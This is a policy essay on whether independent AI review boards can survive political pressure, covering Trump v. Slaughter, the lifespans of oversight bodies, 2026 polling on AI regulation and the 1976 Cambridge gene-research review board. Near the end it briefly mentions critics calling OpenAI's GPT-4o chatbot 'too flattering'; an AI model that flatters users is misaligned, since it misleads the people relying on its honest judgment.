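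On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that voters can hold him responsible only if he can fire the people who use that power for him. The FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against businesses and takes companies to court.

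The decision doesn't settle what happens to every protected official. The Court noted that some bodies have no executive power, and it cited an earlier case that distinguished enforcement from work of an "investigative and informative nature". It also treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that in a separate case that day, the Court upheld the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, gives a narrower basis for that ruling, which is that the administration had not given the governor a chance to answer the accusations against her.

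The three dissenting justices argued that the majority had unsettled more than a century of practice and that it couldn't explain why only the Federal Reserve should be exempt. But the majority's concern about accountability is serious for AI. If a protected board wrongly kept a valuable medical model off the market for a year, voters would have no direct way to punish anyone.

The effects reached beyond the FTC. The next day, the Court declined to hear the case of a fired member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which handles federal employees' appeals (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). Within two weeks, Trump removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission. Its staff could continue routine work, but DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* that the vacancies could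 affect decisions on voting technology and standards.

### What the ruling means for an AI regulator

A federal regulator that could refuse to license a model, or order a company to withdraw one, would almost certainly be using executive power, so Congress probably can't protect its leaders from dismissal. This limit changes little for the three AI bills before Congress in early December, because each would put its regulator inside the Commerce Department. Its main effect is to rule out the more independent agency that some critics of the bills might prefer.

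Congress might still be able to protect a body that only investigates and reports. It could split the work between a regulator that answers to the president and a separate board that tests models, examines incidents and publishes its findings. The president could ignore the board, but its findings would still be public. The privacy board's lawsuit may give an early indication of whether protecting such a board would be lawful, since the privacy board also mainly investigates and advises. However, the D.C. Circuit framed the question as whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove the members at all, so it could decide that Congress hadn't and leave the constitutional question open.

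The Congressional Research Service lists other options that seem to survive the ruling, including Senate confirmation, quorum requirements and supermajority votes. How well these would work for an AI regulator depends on what happens when the board can't act. Suppose that a five-member board must approve each frontier model, approval takes four votes, and the president fires two members who oppose a release. The remaining three can't approve anything, so the president has to nominate replacements whom the Senate will accept. If companies could release a model unless the board objected, firing the two members would let the release go ahead. Even if approval were still required, the remaining three could grant it on their own under a rule that required only two thirds of the members present and set no quorum.

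Blocking every release when a board loses its quorum would be harmful, and a president might threaten to leave the board empty to punish the whole industry. The law could limit both problems by letting a court approve urgent releases, such as security fixes, while seats are empty.

Congress would also find it hard to take the regulator's powers back. As Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion, a president would probably veto a bill that reduced them, so repeal might need two thirds of both houses. Legislators who trust the current president with the power to license AI models should therefore consider whether they would trust later presidents with it.

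The ruling applies only to the federal government. California or New York could still create an AI board whose members the governor can't fire at will, if the state's constitution allows it. Congress could override such a board, but a president couldn't dismiss its members.

### Statutes, executive orders and company policies

| Founded by | Examples | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Reactor committee, since 1957; technology assessment office, 1972–1995; privacy board, since 2004 | Congress |
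| Executive order or agency decision | Vaccine committee, since 1964; gene research committee, 1974–2019; cyber board, emptied after three years of work | The president or an agency head |
| Company policy | Google's council, nine days; DeepMind Health's panel, 2016–2018; Axon's first board, 2018–2022 | Management |

These examples are not a fair sample, but statistics support the pattern in the first two rows. In Carpenter and Lewis's data, compared with agencies founded by executive order, those founded by statute faced about a third of the risk of termination, and those founded by a department's own order faced about two thirds.

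The vaccine and gene research committees lasted for decades without a founding statute, probably because successive officials found them useful, but they had no protection once an official disagreed. Company boards also depend on management's goodwill, and a company's plans can change faster than a government's. Some companies have tried to bind themselves more firmly. Anthropic, for example, can't convert its trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trustees' consent, which makes the trust harder to abolish than a board that exists only in a policy.

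### Survivors and harmless committees

People overestimate how long public bodies last partly because they remember the survivors. Lewis cites the Grain Futures Administration and the U.S. Shipping Board, which few people think of when they call agencies immortal. People's impressions of company boards are probably skewed too. Google's council is well known because it collapsed in public, but a company can end an obscure board without announcing it, so nobody knows how long the typical one lasts.

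A committee may also last a long time because it never bothered anyone. Suppose that 100 quiet committees each face a 2 percent annual risk of closure, and that 100 outspoken ones each face 5 percent because they make enemies. After 20 years, about 67 quiet committees and 36 outspoken ones would remain. Someone who studied only the survivors would find that 65 percent were quiet, and might conclude that good committees avoid conflict.

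Useful but unwelcome work can put a body at risk. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research office in the Agriculture Department, angered members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts, and conservative farm groups and Southern politicians had other complaints. The Eisenhower administration abolished it and moved its functions to two other agencies. An AI committee that warns against popular products would face similar pressure, so its age is weak evidence unless its record also shows which releases it opposed.

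## Does public opinion protect review bodies?

A review body that makes enemies is safer if whoever closes it would lose votes or customers. Americans overwhelmingly tell pollsters that they want independent checks on AI, but a president who dismisses a review board's members has little to fear from people who never hear about it, or who hear about it and vote as they would have anyway.

### Approval, attention and punishment

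Polls tend to mix approval of oversight with how much people care about it and what they would do to defend it. Approval matters most before a review body exists, because it encourages legislators to create one and companies to advertise one. Once the body exists, attention matters more. In the override model, public attention raises p, the chance that an override becomes known. Willingness to punish raises L, the loss if customers then cancel subscriptions or legislators respond to angry voters. A politician who wants to close a review body faces a similar calculation, with votes in place of revenue.

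Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of 1,000 voters approve of independent review. One in ten of them hears that the president has dismissed a review board's members, and a quarter of those who hear change their vote because of it:

1,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 20 votes

Pollsters usually measure approval of review, which is already so high that extending it to every voter would add only five votes. Doubling the share of voters who hear about the dismissals would add 20.

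A small group that cares a lot can also achieve more than a large group that cares a little. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and its main investor got Sam Altman reinstated within days, and the general public played almost no part.

### What the polls found

Most Americans favored having independent experts test AI, according to a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt. The strongest recent result is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), respondents favored such standards even if they slowed development.

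Other pollsters asked about the government's role. Demand Progress, a campaign group, asked whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared several ways of asking about federal oversight. Reuters/Ipsos asked about stricter regulation (summarized in International Business Times, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked instead about the speed of AI development (reported in Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

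| Poll | Sample | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | 2,000 adults, October 2025 | 76% would require proof of safety before release, 12% would not | Campaign group |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, February–March 2026 | 65% say government has done too little, including majorities in both parties | University center |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11, 2026 | 59% to 78% support oversight, depending on the question | Policy group |
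| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, September 24–27, 2026 | 86% support independent safety standards | University |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, September 24–28, 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast (76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans) | News agency and research organization |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Registered voters, early October 2026 | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans want stricter regulation | News agency |

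Demand Progress and the AI Policy Institute both have a stake in what their polls find. Demand Progress's sister organization has lobbied the Senate for binding AI rules. But the percentages in their polls are no higher than in Quinnipiac's, so their involvement probably doesn't explain the large majorities.

The polls are much weaker evidence of what people think about review bodies themselves. People who want independent standards may never have thought about who should appoint a committee or whether it should be able to overrule a company. No major poll seems to have included a question on whether people would punish a politician for closing such a committee.

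### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support varied by 19 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence that wording affects support. The least popular version, which still had 59 percent support, was national security testing of the most capable models, roughly what the Trump administration had just ordered on a voluntary basis.

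A poll question can also include a reason to say yes. In September, nearly eight in ten Quinnipiac respondents favored slowing or stopping AI development to better understand the safety risks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, only a little more than half said slowing AI would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Demand Progress's published results list its question about proving safety right after one that mentions biological weapons and blackmail. If respondents saw the questions in that order, some were probably thinking about those dangers when they answered the one about proving safety.

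Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63 percent, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 percent in September. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent. Pew's figure would have been 75 percent if its unsure respondents had split like everyone else, and still 63 percent if they had all chosen "about right". Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

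People also want things that conflict. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China and nearly eight in ten would slow or stop AI, so close to half of respondents must have said both. A politician who weakened a review body to help American companies compete could therefore also claim public support.

Party differences may be growing. In an Economist/YouGov poll at the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points (YouGov, 2026). In AP-NORC's September poll, after President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, the gap was 22 points. The two polls used different questions and samples, so some of the change may not be real. But if support for review becomes a sign of party loyalty, a president from the party that opposes it will lose few votes by closing a review body.

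### Would voters punish anyone?

Voters who want to punish a party for its record on AI have to believe that the other party would do better. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Disapproval does not necessarily change votes, however, and many of those people would never have voted for him.

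The next presidential election may offer a clearer choice. A December poll by *Transformer*, a news outlet that covers AI policy, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown (Hashim and colleagues). The outlet's editor has argued for stronger AI laws, so it has a view on the question. Voters who want a slowdown may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the front-runners already differ clearly, so voters at least have a way to act on their preference.

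Claims about how much voters care about AI often come from people with something to gain. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called AI "the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election" in a personal essay (Lehane (2026), in *2028*). A poll from the Rainey Center, a policy organization, found that 81 percent considered it essential or important for candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection (Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*). The question combines regulation with job protection, so people who worry only about their jobs would also say yes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who disclosed Microsoft's test in India, said in October that AI was not most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be.

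Campaign polls are even less reliable. In a New York congressional primary, two political groups with opposite views on AI regulation spent a combined $2.55 million. Each shared a poll suggesting that its advertising was working, and the results were very different (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*). A poll reported in Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) suggests that accepting the industry's money can hurt a candidate, but it doesn't show that voters would punish a candidate for abolishing a review board.

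The best evidence that people will act on their dislike of AI comes from votes on data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided what CNBC counted as 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centers. Political Wire reported that they sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and Capital B found only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. The results fit Quinnipiac's polling, in which 72 percent of respondents opposed a data center in their own community, up from 65 percent in March. Support for limiting construction in general was lower, at 56 percent of registered voters and 43 percent of Republicans, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

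Opponents of the data centers mainly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution. They could see the problem and vote on it directly. An AI company that overrides its safety committee does so in private, probably in another state, and voters get no referendum on the model. These votes are evidence that AI companies can lose politically, but not that voters would defend a review committee.

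### Does independent review make people trust a decision?

Review might win public support by making people trust the decisions that pass through it. Christina Pan and colleagues tested this kind of effect in a survey experiment, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022). They showed American Facebook users decisions about posts and randomly attributed each to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries. But whether they agreed with a decision affected their judgment more than who had supposedly made it did.

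In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. A label means that a product passed, so this finding is weak evidence of how people would react to a company that ignored a review body's refusal.

A vaccine experiment gives a better idea of how large such effects might be. In July 2020, Sarah Kreps and colleagues asked 1,971 American adults to choose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines with randomly assigned features. People were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose a vaccine endorsed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention than one endorsed by President Trump. Full FDA approval, rather than emergency authorization, raised the chance of choosing a vaccine by about 3 points,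 while increasing its effectiveness from 50 to 90 percent raised it by 16. Expert approval mattered, but effectiveness mattered more, and the same may be true of chatbots.

No published experiment seems to test how people respond when a company releases a frontier model despite a review committee's objection, which is the case that matters most here. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen group about such an objection and ask everyone whether they would use the model. Detecting a drop from 50 to 45 percent would take about 1,570 people in each group, which is affordable. The answers would probably exaggerate the effect, since it is easier to say one would cancel a useful subscription than to cancel it.

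### Citizens review gene research in Cambridge

In 1976, public alarm led Cambridge, Massachusetts, to create a review body for recombinant DNA research. Harvard was planning a laboratory there for experiments that required the second-highest of the four federal levels of containment. Some of its biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long been hostile to Harvard, held crowded public hearings. In July the city council called for a three-month pause in such experiments, which it later extended. It also had the city manager appoint the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

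The city manager chose eight residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. They included a former mayor, a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer and a philosopher of science. For about four months they questioned scientists on both sides and visited laboratories. They also held a mock trial in which supporters and opponents of the research argued their cases and cross-examined each other.

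In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra precautions. These included better training, weakened bacteria, monitoring for escaped organisms and a community representative on each institution's safety committee. The members defended the public's right to decide, writing that such choices "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". In February the council passed an ordinance based largely on the recommendations. It banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment and set up a permanent city committee. Unlike the federal guidelines, the ordinance also bound private companies.

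Public pressure had created the board, but it did not dictate the board's conclusion. Members had months to learn, and the pause meant they didn't have to decide before an experiment began. Less flattering explanations are also possible. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were powerful local employers, and a city manager who wanted to avoid a long fight could have chosen moderate people. Outside scientists could also explain the field's risks openly, while much of what matters about a frontier model is a trade secret. Still, review didn't drive the industry away. Biotechnology companies later clustered in Cambridge, which still has a biosafety committee.

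### Did opinion move policy in 2026?

In early June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft AI law that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

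A change in public opinion does not explain the shift well, because poll results changed little. In February, before the Hugging Face attack, nearly two thirds of Americans said AI was moving too fast, and about as many said so in September. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that large majorities supported oversight. If public support had been enough for Congress to act, it could have done so in the spring.

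The summer's incidents probably mattered more. They may have persuaded legislators directly, or drawn attention to an opinion voters already held. On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals, including Kokotajlo, wrote to the Senate's leaders urging a strong response to the incidents and to whistleblowers' accounts (ARI, 2026). Signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further.

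The December bills meet many of these demands, but that doesn't show the letter led to them. The signatories had wanted such rules for some time, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators were already preparing a bipartisan bill a week before the letter. The letter also went to the Senate, but two of the three bills came from House members.

Trahan's change of position on state laws also has a simpler explanation. Obernolte, a Republican, isn't formally a sponsor of her revised bill, so she had less need to compromise, and her party had just won control of the next Congress. Dated drafts and comments would be better evidence of why she changed her position, as they would be of a committee's influence on a company.

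Congress has also passed none of these bills. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The administration changed its policy fastest, announcing the companies' voluntary accord on September 29. Quinnipiac published its poll the next day, so the poll can't have caused the accord, although the White House was already under pressure over the incidents. At most, public opinion seems to have made it easier for politicians to act once something else had made AI urgent.

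### When attention fades

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described how an alarming event often makes the public enthusiastic about solving a problem, and how interest then declines as people realize how much the solution would cost. He added that organizations founded during the enthusiasm often outlast it.

This is a serious problem for a regulator that starts slowly. If the number of people following the issue halved every six months, only an eighth would remain at the end of the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, and the 20 votes in the earlier example would shrink to two or three. A weak law could make this worse by letting legislators claim they had solved the problem. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) made this argument in October about a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers.

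AI may be an exception to Downs's pattern because new models and incidents keep arriving, though people can also get used to incidents. It seems safer to assume that public attention will fall, and to use it while it lasts to secure protections that don't depend on it, such as a founding statute, a quorum rule and several years of funding.

### When the public wants the wrong thing

Public attention can also do harm if a review committee's members start deciding by what is popular. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to workers, while 62 percent worried that it might escape control and endanger humanity. A committee that followed these numbers might spend its time on layoffs, which it can do little about, instead of on hidden flaws in a model's behavior.

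The public doesn't always want more caution. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a chatbot model that many users loved and critics considered too flattering, with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. A committee that tried to withdraw a similar model on safety grounds would face the same anger. Its independence probably wouldn't protect it much, because people in the Facebook experiment judged a decision mainly by whether they agreed with it.

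The Cambridge board suggests a way to involve the public without letting it decide individual cases. The board's members came from the public, but they heard the evidence before voting and wrote general rules instead of ruling on one unpopular laboratory. An AI committee could similarly hold public hearings on how much risk is acceptable when it sets its release standard, then judge each model against that standard in private.
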